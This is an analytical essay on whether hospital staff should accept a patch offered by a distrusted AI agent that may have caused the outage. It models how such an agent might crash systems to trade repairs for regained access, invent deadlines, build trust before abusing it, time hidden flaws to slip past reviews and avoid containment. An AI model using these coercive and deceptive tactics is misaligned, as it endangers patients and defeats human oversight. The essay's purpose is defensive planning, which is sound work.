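Trusted software projects also check their own contributors' work. In March 2021 someone added a backdoor to PHP's source code under the names of two well-known developers, labeled as a typo fix. Other developers noticed within hours, long before any release. An operator who installs a PHP update on the day it appears relies on that earlier scrutiny, whereas nobody has checked the agent's code before it reaches the hospital.

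Responders can often act fast without accepting the offered help, which answers those who favour speed and might reply that the objection does nothing to stop the crashes or help the patients. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations that couldn't install the PHP fix to take their systems offline. The network company Cloudflare filtered suspicious requests before they reached its customers' sites. PHP published settings that closed some of the routes to attack, but warned that these "do not make an installation safe".

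Turning off an unnecessary feature can protect against unknown problems as well as known ones, as one of those settings showed. It disabled the tracking of file upload progress, a feature that later proved to be part of phpAfterShell. An administrator who had turned the feature off in October and left it off therefore had some protection from a flaw that nobody had yet found.

Temporary measures fail too. During the Log4j emergency, Apache recommended a setting that disabled the dangerous lookups, then withdrew the advice when the setting turned out not to block every route of attack. Amazon released a tool that repaired Java programs while they were running. In 2022 Yuval Avrahami of Palo Alto Networks showed that the tool would run any program named "java" with high privileges, which let a malicious program with that name take over the machine. The tool added new code, which itself needed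 vetting. A measure that only removes something is usually safer, but it can remove something people need. ITPro notes that Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice on the flaws.

In the hospital case, the deadline depends on the agent's claim that the fault will reach the backups within an hour. The staff can remove that deadline without installing anything by disconnecting the backups. Doing so saves the backups if the claim is true, but means losing a day of fresh copies if it is false. The staff should first check that the last copy is intact, since an agent planning to destroy today's records might want a gap in the backups.

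The case for immediate use is stronger when responders can't pause anything while they check the help. Suppose a chemical reactor keeps heating up whatever its operators do, and an AI they distrust offers a shutdown sequence. If an explosion is nearly certain without the sequence, and using it can do no worse than cause the same explosion, the operators have little to lose by trying it. They would have much more to lose if they also had to give the AI control of the plant's other reactors.

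## The case for deciding the rules of acceptance before the crisis

Hospital directors who prefer a precommitted rule would decide, months before an emergency, what staff may accept from an AI they distrust and who has to agree. The main argument for deciding early, even though everyone will know more on the day, rests on what economists call time inconsistency. The best plan for a future decision can stop looking best when the time comes to carry it out, even if nobody's goals have changed and nothing unexpected has happened.

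### Why a good rule looks wrong on the day

Suppose the agent wants its administrator access back and can get it only by crashing the servers and offering to repair them in exchange. If the hospitals refuse, the longer outage causes 50 units of harm. If they accept, the outage is shorter but the agent regains its access, which brings the total harm to 30 units. Accepting is better once the servers are down. An agent that can work this out will crash the servers, and the hospitals will suffer 30 units of harm. If it were sure they would refuse, it would have no reason to cause the crash, and they would suffer none. The directors should therefore want a rule against trading access for repairs, even though staff will want to break it during an outage.

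The rule does harm when a server crashes by accident. If the agent makes the same offer after an accidental crash, refusing it loses an extra 20 units, while each deliberate crash that the rule prevents saves 30. The rule is worthwhile if it prevents more than two deliberate crashes for every three accidental ones.

The standard account of the problem is *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Kydland and Prescott. In one example, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain, but would build dams to protect any houses that were there. People know this, so they build, and the government has to pay for the dams. This can happen even if officials weigh the whole future correctly, because by the time they decide about the dams, the houses are already there and the decision can no longer discourage anyone from building them. The Royal Swedish Academy of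 Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, points out that the problem arises even when the government and its citizens want the same thing.

A hostile AI wants something different, which makes hostage-taking a closer comparison. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used game theory to work out when a government would want to commit to never negotiating. *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) describes two ways such a pledge can fail. The kidnappers may capture someone so important that the government regrets the pledge. Or they may believe the pledge and attack anyway, because they also value publicity or martyrdom. A rule against rewarding an AI can fail in the same ways.

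### Tying oneself to the mast

A rule can also be useful when there is nobody to deter, because people may judge badly under pressure. In *Egonomics, or the art of self-management* (1978), the economist Thomas Schelling described people who want to quit smoking or lose weight as if each were two people competing for control. He noted that the one who gives in to temptation needs to win only occasionally to spoil the other's plan. Similarly, a hospital that refuses the agent's code on nine nights and installs it on the tenth loses most of the benefit of refusing.

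The social theorist Jon Elster named this kind of self-control after Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. His chapter *Ulysses Revisited* lists several ways to do it. People can remove an option, make it more burdensome, delay access to it, or keep themselves from learning that it exists. The hospitals could use all of these methods by building servers that reject code without a signature from someone off site, requiring anyone who waives the rule to explain it to the board, imposing a review period, and having an outsider read the agent's messages.

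In *Ulysses Unbound*, the political economist Pelc (2026) asks how the crew know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one now begging for release. Night staff would face the same question if the chief executive who signed the rule phoned at three in the morning and told them to install the patch. The rule has to state that such an order doesn't count, or it will bind only people too junior to override it.

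Elster later doubted that political rules are mainly self-binding. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he says that people in politics mostly try to bind others, and recalls that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. A hospital board that writes a rule about AI help likewise binds the engineers and nurses who will have to cope with the outage. They should help write the rule, partly because they know which delays would injure patients.

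Rules set in advance also need someone to enforce them. Partisan Review (1984), discussing Schelling's work, notes that the law rarely helps people enforce a promise against their later selves. For example, people cannot have themselves locked up on a "fat farm" against their later wishes. Organisations can do better, because they can give a key or a veto to someone else. Schelling's examples include giving authority to a trustworthy friend, and a hospital could give it to an outside security firm.

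### Ackerman's emergency constitution

In *The Emergency Constitution*, the legal scholar Ackerman (2004) proposed a rule for a similar problem. After a terrorist attack, a government may need unusual powers, such as detaining suspects on little evidence, but it will be tempted to keep them. Under Ackerman's rule, the powers lapse unless a growing share of the legislature votes to renew them. By the seventh or eighth month, renewal requires 80%, so a vote of 79 to 21 in favour would end the powers.

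The rising threshold is meant to affect behaviour well before the last vote. Leaders who know they will soon need their opponents' support have a reason to use the powers mildly. Legislators who voted for the emergency during the panic can later vote against it without seeming weak. Ackerman contrasts this with Israel, where a simple majority can renew a state of emergency every year and one has been in force since the country's creation.

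The hospitals could apply the same idea to an AI's help, on a scale of hours and days. In the version below, a panel of five people decides, and none of them runs the affected servers.

| Stage | Ackerman's emergency powers | Hospitals' use of the AI's help |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Executive alone, for one week, or two if the legislature is not in session | Incident leader alone, for four hours |
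| First renewal | Simple majority, for two to three months | Three of the five, for one day |
| Later renewals | 60%, then 70%, for two months each | Four of the five, for three days |
| After that | 80%, every two months | All five, every three days |

Requiring more panel members to agree protects against persuasion if they judge independently. If the agent has a 30% chance of talking any one person into accepting harmful help, it has a 16% chance of persuading at least three of the five, 3% for at least four, and about 0.2% for all five. If they all read the same message and react alike, the chance stays at 30%, so some members should see only the engineers' findings. But a panel that must be unanimous will reject sound help 41% of the time, even if each member independently recognises it nine times in ten.

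Ackerman's scheme needs two changes before it suits AI help. It gives leaders the most freedom at the start, when they know least, but hidden code can do the most damage in the first minute. During the four hours, the incident leader should therefore be allowed to use only information that staff have confirmed and take only steps that staff can fully reverse. Ackerman would also forbid some extreme measures throughout an emergency. For the hospitals, these might include reconnecting the agent to the network.

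The other change is that engineers need to start building a replacement on the day they install the agent's patch. A government can release a detainee when permission runs out, but if the patch is all that keeps the servers running, removing it brings back the crashes. Without a replacement, the panel will vote to renew every time, and the expiry date will have no effect.

Creating a procedure for accepting help may also lead people to use it too often. Ackerman takes seriously the worry that officials with emergency powers will find more emergencies. The Roman Republic dealt with this by barring consuls from appointing themselves dictator and by limiting dictators to six months. Ackerman counts about ninety dictators in three hundred years, none of whom overstayed. The hospitals could copy the first safeguard by having someone other than the incident leader declare the emergency.

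### What plans for loss of control ask for

People who plan for AI emergencies also want decisions made early. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that improvising everything would take too long and that governments need ready-made tools. Somani and colleagues, writing for the research organisation RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They ask AI developers to set out how they would escalate, practise it regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) propose a warning scale from 0 (normal operation) to 5 (control has fundamentally failed). They want technical staff and executives to agree on their responses before an AI crosses a threshold.

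Stix and colleagues concentrate on what an AI can access, because researchers still understand too little about which abilities and tendencies lead to loss of control. They ask organisations to examine where they use an AI, what resources it could act through, and what permissions it has, and to limit those permissions to the minimum the task needs. They also call for emergency plans that are easy to put into effect.

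*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates accidents from deliberate resistance. For accidents, such as AI systems setting each other off faster than people can follow, it recommends circuit-breakers that automatically cut connections when activity passes a set limit, much as stock exchanges halt trading in a crash. People can reset them quickly. For an AI trying to escape control, the paper recommends deliberate escalation, in which increasingly senior people authorise harsher steps. Each step stays in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because a dormant copy could otherwise start up again once the measures were lifted.

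The hospital staff don't know whether they are dealing with an accident or an enemy, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't explain how to tell. They can still use both halves of the framework. They would cut the agent off automatically, as they would in an accident, and reconnect it only after a deliberate decision, as they would with an enemy, losing some time if they are wrong.

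The main recommendations of Somani and colleagues, Stix and colleagues, and Gruetzemacher do not include a rule for help that the AI itself offers. Gruetzemacher comes closest, warning that a contained AI may use persuasion or deception to avoid elimination. Gruetzemacher also discusses sending another AI to hunt the first, and notes that the second AI would probably need to be just as unconstrained. Responders would then have to decide how far to trust a second powerful system. The policy of keeping the AI contained until staff have verified that the threat is gone implies part of a rule, because under that policy an AI cannot earn its release by being helpful.

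### Three objections

Critics of fixed rules say that nobody can foresee the crisis. Ackerman sets out this argument as a defence of France's constitution, which lets the president take whatever measures an emergency requires. Since drafters can't know what will threaten the country, any limit they set might rule out the one measure that would save it. But the same provision lets the president decide how long the emergency lasts. Charles de Gaulle used it in 1961 against an attempted military revolt in Algeria, and drew criticism for keeping it in force for months after the revolt failed.

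This objection works best against rules about outcomes, such as "never install the agent's code." A rule about procedure settles who decides, what they must check first and how long they must wait, and it can be written without knowing what the AI will offer. Hostage negotiators rely on such rules. *Negotiating with Terrorists* (2004) lists some of their standard guidelines, such as gaining time and avoiding deadlines, which apply whatever the hostage-taker demands. An outcome rule can also be more flexible than a flat ban. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule may require the same response every time or different responses in different circumstances.

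Procedures still depend on some foresight, since the panel must be reachable when the phones are down. They also need a clear provision for exceptions. Kydland and Prescott suggested making economic rules slow to change "in all but emergency situations", but a rule written for emergencies can't use that exception because it would always apply.

A more serious objection is that delay kills people when the help is real. In the server example, the rule adds 20 units of harm whenever the crash is accidental. Good preparation can reduce that harm. If the hospitals stock paper charts and rehearse using them, refusing help might do 25 units of harm instead of 50, less than the 30 from accepting it. Staff would then have no reason to break the rule, and the agent would have no reason to expect them to. Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders are more likely to shut down networks and power supplies,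 and an AI is more likely to believe they will, if society can survive the shutdown.

Sometimes no preparation will be enough. The operators of the overheating reactor, for example, have nothing to lose by trying the AI's shutdown sequence. The rule could allow an exception when people outside the team confirm that disaster is otherwise almost certain and that the help gives the AI no power elsewhere. Alternatively, officials could break the law openly and then accept punishment unless the public approves, an approach Ackerman attributes to the legal scholars Oren Gross and Mark Tushnet. Ackerman fears that open lawlessness would spread. That danger seems smaller in a hospital, where an engineer who breaks the rule answers to a board and a regulator, but the engineer may not know until much later whether the code was safe.

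The third objection is that an AI which knows the rules can plan around them. If it knows that staff test code for 48 hours, it can write code that misbehaves on the third day. It could also fake the conditions for an exception, impersonate a panel member, or wait for a holiday weekend. But an AI can also plan around people who have no rules, because frightened people with a failing system are fairly predictable. Kydland and Prescott's argument requires only that others can partly predict what officials will do.

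To deter the AI, the hospitals need to publish the rule that help never earns access, but they can keep secret which tests they will run. Kydland and Prescott mention in a footnote that choosing at random is sometimes the best strategy against an opponent, though never necessary against nature. Suppose staff have time to run three of ten possible tests, and the AI's code has a hidden flaw that only one of the ten would reveal. If the AI knows which three they will run, it can make sure the flaw passes. If staff pick the three at random after the code arrives, they have a 30% chance of catching it. An AI with access to the hospitals' systems may have read the whole plan, including the list of tests, so staff should keep that list on paper and use dice to pick the tests.

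## Comparing the three policies in one calculation

How long the hospital staff should test the agent's code, and whether they should use it at all, depends on how far they distrust the agent and how much each hour of delay hurts. A simple model puts these on one scale. Its numbers are made up, so it cannot tell anyone how often a real AI's help is harmful, but it does make clear what a supporter of each policy has to believe. It uses six quantities:

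- p, the chance that the help hides harm
- L, the loss if it does
- B, the benefit of genuine help used at once
- d, the benefit lost for each hour of waiting
- t, the hours that review takes
- s, the share of harmful offers that review catches

The average value of each policy is then:

- Refusal: 0
- Immediate use: (1 − p)B − pL
- Review: (1 − p)(B − dt) − p(1 − s)L

Refusal counts as 0, so a positive number means that a policy is better than repairing the servers without the agent. Staff who install the patch immediately get the full benefit if it is genuine and the full loss if it isn't. Staff who review it first lose some of the benefit, because the servers stay down during the review, but they suffer the loss only if they miss a harmful patch. If they catch one, they reject it and the result is 0.

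Suppose a genuine patch is worth 100 units, a harmful one does 1,000 units of damage, and review takes four hours. Staff think there is a 20% chance of hidden harm, each hour of waiting loses 5 units (d), and review catches 90% of harmful offers. Immediate use is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000, or −120. Review is worth 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 1,000, or 44, so review is best. The table adds four variations. Where it lists d as 20, staff believe that figure, perhaps because the agent told them so, but the true figure is still 5.

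| Situation | p | d | s | Immediate use | Review | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious staff, true deadline | 20% | 5 | 90% | −120 | 44 | Review |
| Suspicious staff, false urgency | 20% | 20 | 90% | −120 | −4 | Refusal |
| Trusting staff, true deadline | 5% | 5 | 90% | 45 | 71 | Review |
| Trusting staff, false urgency | 5% | 20 | 90% | 45 | 14 | Immediate use |
| Suspicious staff, careless review | 20% | 5 | 50% | −120 | −36 | Refusal |

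### Why false urgency works better on people who trust the AI

Only the formula for review contains d, so a false deadline makes review look worse without making immediate use look any better. Staff who skip review because of it choose whichever of the other two policies they already preferred. If p is below B/(B + L), which is 1 in 11 here, or about 9%, they install the code unread. If p is higher, they refuse the code, so the hospitals lose the 44 units that review would have been worth and the agent gains nothing.

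In this example, an agent that wants staff to skip their checks has to lower their suspicion before it invents a deadline. Suppose it has done both, and the real chance of harm is still 20%. Staff expect to gain 45 units by installing the patch at once, but on average they lose 120. The agent doesn't need to exaggerate the urgency much. Staff who put the chance of harm at 5% stop reviewing once they believe that each hour of delay loses them about 12 units. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) found similar tipping points in a model of workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. A tiny difference in how well a worker spots errors can change which option is best.

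An agent can persuade staff who distrust it to use its patch by exaggerating the danger as well as the deadline, because a worse outage makes a genuine patch worth more. Suppose it convinces them that they will lose 300 units within four hours without the patch. Immediate use then appears to be worth 40 and review −20, even with a 20% chance of hidden harm.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents an extreme version of this problem as a dialogue. An unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life, and Pascal hands over the wallet. In a sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. The hospitals have a simpler defence, because a patch for an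 outage can't be worth more than ending the outage. They can work out that limit themselves, ideally before they read the agent's message.

### How doctors handle the same choice

Doctors often have to choose between treating a patient at once, sending the patient home and testing first. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews a method for making this choice that dates back to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer. The method compares the average outcome of each option at every probability of disease. Testing is best at intermediate probabilities, where the result could change what the doctor does.

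Urgency narrows this middle range. One group of researchers asked doctors about imaginary hospital patients with HIV and possible tuberculosis. From the answers, they estimated that testing a stable patient makes sense when the probability of tuberculosis is between about 8% and 97%. For an unstable patient the range is 0.08% to 23%, and above that the doctor should start treatment without a test. The range for the agent's patch also narrows. When each hour loses 5 units, review is the best policy if the chance of harm is between 2% and 44%. When staff believe that each hour loses 20, the range is 8% to 17%. But unlike a doctor, who can examine the patient, the staff may have only the agent's word for how urgent the case is.

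Doctors don't seem to follow the formula by instinct. De Rooij and colleagues report that most would not treat for tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, although the calculated threshold is 2% to 3%. This may be because doctors mind a death they cause more than one they fail to prevent. Hospital staff may feel the same about installing a bad patch, in which case they will refuse more often than they would if they followed the model.

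Checking is a waste of time if no result would change the decision. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) tested whether AI models know when to check a partner's reliability, and found that skipping the check was best in 32 of 74 scenarios. Of the 108 unnecessary checks the models made, 61 could not have improved the decision. Staff should therefore agree before a review on what findings would make them reject the patch. If nothing would, they may as well install it without the review.

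### What the model leaves out

In the model, reviewers never reject good help. If they wrongly reject a share f of genuine offers, the first part of the review formula becomes (1 − p)(1 − f)(B − dt). For trusting staff with the true deadline, review is no longer better than immediate use once f exceeds about a third. The unanimous panel of five, with its 41% rejection rate, is above that threshold. Even if it caught every harmful offer, its review would be worth just under 45 units, no more than installing the patch at once.

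The model also fixes the length of the review, but in practice staff can check for longer and catch more. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a rule from the theory of searching for lost objects, in which each further hour finds the same fraction of what earlier hours missed. If four hours catch 90% of harmful offers, the first hour catches 44% and the first two catch 68%. Trusting staff who know the true deadline should then check for about three hours, which catches more than 80%. If they believe that each hour loses 20 units, the best length falls to about 43 minutes, which catches only a third. So when staff can choose the length of the review, the false deadline shortens it rather than eliminating it, but most harmful offers still get through.

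Trust also shortens checks. Lijo had an AI model review financial briefs drafted by another AI, after planting a wrong figure in some of them. The reviewer could look up each of the nine figures at a small cost. In one comparison, 30% of the drafts were wrong. When Lijo told the reviewer this, no errors got through. When Lijo said that only 3% were wrong, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained an error. The reviewers were AI models following costs written into their instructions, so people may behave differently. But if people react similarly, an agent that lowers p will also lower s, and the table understates the effect of trust-building.

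Waiting helps only if somebody learns something in the meantime. With ordinary software, other users find many of the faults. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, found that suppliers had revised or withdrawn 20 of 112 security patches, and suggested waiting 10 or 30 days before installing one. They joked that this would work much less well if everybody waited. Nobody else will install the agent's 300 lines, so the hospitals will learn only what their own tests reveal.

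L is the least certain figure. If it is 3,200 instead of 1,000, review by suspicious staff is worth nothing, and above that they should refuse the patch. L must also account for rare disasters, not just what a harmful patch usually does. If one harmful patch in 1,000 causes a loss of 10 million units, that alone adds 10,000 to the average. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argues that past experience can't establish the chances of the most extreme disasters, so the result of a calculation like this can depend mainly on what someone assumes about the worst case. Nordhaus, another economist, notes that in the most extreme version of this argument the expected loss is infinite. L is large but limited for the hospitals, while it may have no limit for an AI that might escape and copy itself. In that case, the result mostly reflects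 the assumption put into the formula.

An average can also mislead when a loss is permanent. Even the best policy for suspicious staff leaves a 2% chance of the 1,000-unit loss. Over 30 such emergencies, the chance of at least one such loss is about 45%, and if the first one closes the hospitals, later gains can't make up for it. Economists use the term quasi-option value for what people gain by learning more before they commit to something irreversible, as the OECD explains in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. In the model this gain is psL, the harm that review prevents, which is 180 units for the suspicious staff, against 16 for the delay. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should give something up to keep the option of preventing it later. The hospitals do this when they delay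 installing the patch, since they can still accept it tomorrow but can't always undo it.

Finally, the agent can influence the numbers. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagine a terrorist who reads the defenders' ranking of likely attacks and chooses one from the middle of the list, which makes the ranking wrong. Likewise, an agent that knows staff will install its code once their suspicion falls below 9% can behave well until then. Its advice may also affect which other facts staff look for, a problem that *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyses for AI advice in general.

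Brown and Cox recommend choosing the policy with the best worst case over a range of plausible probabilities. If p could be anywhere from 5% to 30% and the deadline is the true one, immediate use is worth between 45 and −230 and review between 71 and 26, so review is the safer choice. If d might also be as high as 20, review could be worth as little as −16, and refusal has the best worst case. Staff therefore have much less reason to refuse if they can establish the real deadline for themselves or remove it by disconnecting the backups.

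### Where the evidence comes in

People who accept this calculation can still disagree about which values to use in it. Estimating p requires knowing how much a record of good help should reassure anyone. If harmful patches were random accidents, then by the statistical rule Lijo uses, about 137 thoroughly checked patches in a row without a problem would justify skipping a review that costs 5 units an hour. But a hostile AI could supply 137 good patches on purpose, so the evidence on p has to come from cases in which someone built trust in order to abuse it. The evidence on d comes from cases in which swindlers and attackers invented deadlines.

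The usual values of t in software are far too long for an emergency. GitHub, where many programmers share code, has a tool called Dependabot that proposes updates and can hold back new releases for a set time. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that seven days was the most common delay among early users. The agent's patch would be worthless after 20 hours, even at the true rate. The evidence on t is about whether people keep to a review period at all during a crisis. Responders can reduce L through staged adoption.

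The remaining variable, s, determines whether a review in the table is worth 44 units or −36. The value of s depends on how well tired and frightened people check things when they think they have little time.

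## Whether people check less when time is short

In *Decision Making* (1977), Irving Janis and Leon Mann argued that people facing a dangerous choice consider whether it is risky to carry on or to change, whether they can hope to find something better, and whether they have time to look for it. If they see risks either way but think they have time to find a better answer, they search carefully and weigh what they find, which Janis and Mann called vigilance. If they think a better answer exists but time is running out, they become hypervigilant. They search frantically, jump from one option to another, and seize on whatever promises quick relief without noticing its drawbacks.

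According to this theory, the effect of time pressure depends on how much time people believe they have, so a false deadline should do as much damage as a true one. If a hospital's servers are down, staff who believe the agent's "within the hour" deadline would search less well than if they thought they had until morning.

Janis and Mann predicted that people search most carefully under moderate stress and less carefully when stress is low or high, but the evidence is mixed. Tait (1986), in *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress*, surveyed executives at 263 manufacturing companies that had opened or expanded plants, or were planning to. Of Tait's four measures of careful search, only the number of alternatives the executives considered fitted the prediction, and only weakly. Companies plan new factories over months or years, so the survey is limited evidence about how people act when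 they have an hour.

### Fear without a deadline

In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan ran a more direct test with 101 students. They solved problems on a computer that tracked which answer options they looked at and in what order. Some were threatened with electric shocks, and part of that group believed they could control the shocks. The rest faced no threat. The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had looked at every option, a mistake known as premature closure, and they looked through the options less systematically. Believing they could control the shocks did not help. How students searched was also related to whether they answered correctly.

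Keinan's students had no time limit and could have looked at every option without penalty, but fear alone made some of them stop early. Similarly, the hospitals can remove the agent's deadline by disconnecting the backups, which will give staff more time, but the staff may still be frightened for their patients and keep cutting their checks short.

Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981), in *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, proposed that threats affect individuals, groups and organisations in much the same way. People under threat take in less information from fewer sources, and a few senior people make more of the decisions. Both changes push them towards the response they know best. This threat rigidity can be useful when the threat is familiar. The paper reviewed earlier research and added no new data. DeBode, Mazzei and colleagues (2025), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, found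 that management researchers often use the theory without keeping to its assumptions and still need to clarify which threats make people rigid and under what conditions.

Hypervigilance and threat rigidity can have opposite effects on how people respond to an offer of help. A hypervigilant engineer rushes to adopt the new solution, while a rigid one falls back on an old habit. If the hospital staff have installed the agent's patches every week for two years, both tendencies lead them to install this one, but if they have always tested patches first, rigidity might lead them to test this one too.

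*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by LeBlanc and others in which paramedics treated a simulated heart patient. Under high stress they still carried out well-rehearsed steps, but their overall performance, communication and memory of the case got worse. Ambulance staff interviewed for the paper described the same experience as "falling to the level of training." Stressed engineers may likewise run all their usual tests but forget to tell each other about an odd result.

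### The robot that everyone followed

The best-known experiment on following a machine in an emergency is *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology. A robot labelled as an emergency guide led each volunteer to a meeting room, but for half of them it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. While the volunteers were in the meeting room, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers came out, the robot was pointing to an exit they had not used before, though they could also leave the way they had come in. All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had just seen it get lost.

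The researchers then tried three variations with five or six people each. In two, the robot broke down on the way to the meeting room, and the experimenter told the volunteers it had broken. Nearly all the volunteers still followed it when the alarm sounded. In the third, a robot that had broken down earlier pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking part of the doorway. Two of the six volunteers tried to go in, two stood by the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left the way they had come.

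The small sample matters less for the main finding because the result was so lopsided. If 13 out of 13 people follow a robot they have just seen get lost, one can be 95% confident that at least 79% of similar people would do the same. The variations had too few participants to support an estimate like this.

A bigger problem is that every volunteer heard the alarm. With no comparison group that met the robot in calm conditions, the experiment cannot show that the emergency made people more willing to follow it. Some volunteers may have guessed that the fire was part of the study and that a university would not put them in danger. Others may have assumed that an official guide robot would lead them to an exit they did not know about. The robot that got lost also reached the meeting room eventually, so volunteers may have thought it was slow rather than wrong.

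The same group got different results in emergencies simulated on a computer, where many people stopped following a robot after it had guided them badly. In a 2017 paper, the group had people navigate virtual mazes, and their reported trust in the robot fell by about half after it performed poorly. Those who trusted it less were also less likely to use it again. People therefore don't always follow a bad guide in an emergency, though they may do so more readily with a physical robot in a real corridor full of smoke.

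### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

Experiments on AI advice can isolate the effect of time better, because researchers can give people similar tasks with and without a time limit. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) did this in *Stuck on Suggestions* with 28 people who examine tissue samples for a living. More than half had over 15 years' experience. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working model that was very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest.

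To measure reliance, the researchers calculated how far each person's final estimate was from their own earlier estimate and from the AI's. Reliance is the first distance divided by the sum of the two, so it is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who copies it. If a pathologist first says 20%, the AI says 40% and the pathologist settles on 30%, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 0.5.

Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, which would move the final answer in the example from 29.6% to 30.8%. If the countdown made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 17 times in 1,000 (p = 0.017).

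This measure counts movement away from the AI's estimate as well as toward it. A pathologist who moved from 20% to 10% when the AI's estimate was 40% would still score 10 ÷ (30 + 10), or 0.25. People rarely give the same estimate twice, and hurried estimates probably vary more, so some of the increase may be noise. In a separate analysis that accounted for direction, the weight given to the AI's estimate also rose, from 0.41 without the countdown to 0.48 with it.

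Relying more on advice makes sense when the advice is better than one's own hurried guess. Working alone, the experts were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI, they were off by 11.7 without the countdown and 12.2 with it. They were therefore more accurate with both the AI and the countdown than with neither.

The harmful cases are those where someone changes a right answer to a wrong one. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum that one kind of DNA test needs. In 38 of 560 estimates (about 7%), experts switched from right to wrong after seeing a wrong figure from the AI, 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. Their final answers in these cases were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, but that comparison is based on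 very few cases.

The AI's advice also corrected 29 wrong answers, fewer than the 38 right answers it made wrong. Yet it made the average estimate more accurate. Advice can improve most estimates slightly and still lead doctors to make more wrong choices.

### Puzzles against the clock

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect among members of the public. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The researchers measured overreliance as the share of second-best and wrong recommendations that people followed. In the main comparison, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with no clock and others with a timer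 showing a suggested limit of 60 seconds per puzzle, which they could exceed.

| When the AI's answer appeared | Faulty advice followed (no timer → timer) | Seconds per puzzle | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together with the puzzle | 41% → 59% | 76 → 41 | 77% → 74% |
| After the person's own first answer | 36% → 44% | 79 → 55 | 79% → 76% |
| Never | – | 86 → 44 | 66% → 51% |

The increase from 41% to 59% is unlikely to be chance, yet scores hardly fell. Only 40% of the recommendations were faulty, so the 18-percentage-point increase affected about 7% of the puzzles. A second-best medicine also earned half marks. Even if people would otherwise have solved all of those puzzles perfectly, they would have lost only about 5 points. People without an AI lost 15 points when the timer appeared, so here too the advice prevented most of the drop in scores from hurrying.

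That protection depends on how much harm a mistake does. In the puzzles, a wrong medicine lost one mark, no more than a right one gained. In the hospital calculation, a harmful patch does ten times as much harm as a good patch does good, so the same increase in overreliance would matter much more.

An earlier experiment in the same paper, in which 159 people alternated between five-minute periods with and without a timer, found no clear effect of time pressure. When the AI's answer came with the puzzle, overreliance was 51% without the timer and 56% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked with the timer kept hurrying after it was gone, which made the timed and untimed periods harder to compare. If hospital staff behave similarly, they may keep skipping checks the next day, when they have time to do them.

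It also matters whether people answer before or after seeing the AI's answer. Swaroop and colleagues looked separately at the half of their participants who followed faulty advice most often. On hard puzzles with the timer running, these people scored 55% when they saw the AI's answer at once and 70% when they had to give their own first. The analysis was exploratory, but the hospitals could copy the method with little effort by having each engineer write down a diagnosis before opening the agent's message.

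Time pressure can even reduce people's reliance on an AI. The paper describes work by Cao and others in which people gave an answer, saw the AI's answer and could then change their own. Shortening the time for this last step usually made them rely on the AI less, presumably because they had no time to reconsider. Engineers already busy with their own repair may therefore ignore a late offer of help, whether it is good or bad, while those without a plan may be more likely to accept it.

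### When the AI explains itself

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, a task at which people do little better than chance without help. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's, and could then revise their own. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was right half the time. Normally, each correct answer earned a 50-cent bonus. In one version, people also lost 80 cents for each mistake. In another, they earned the bonus only if they answered within 30 seconds.

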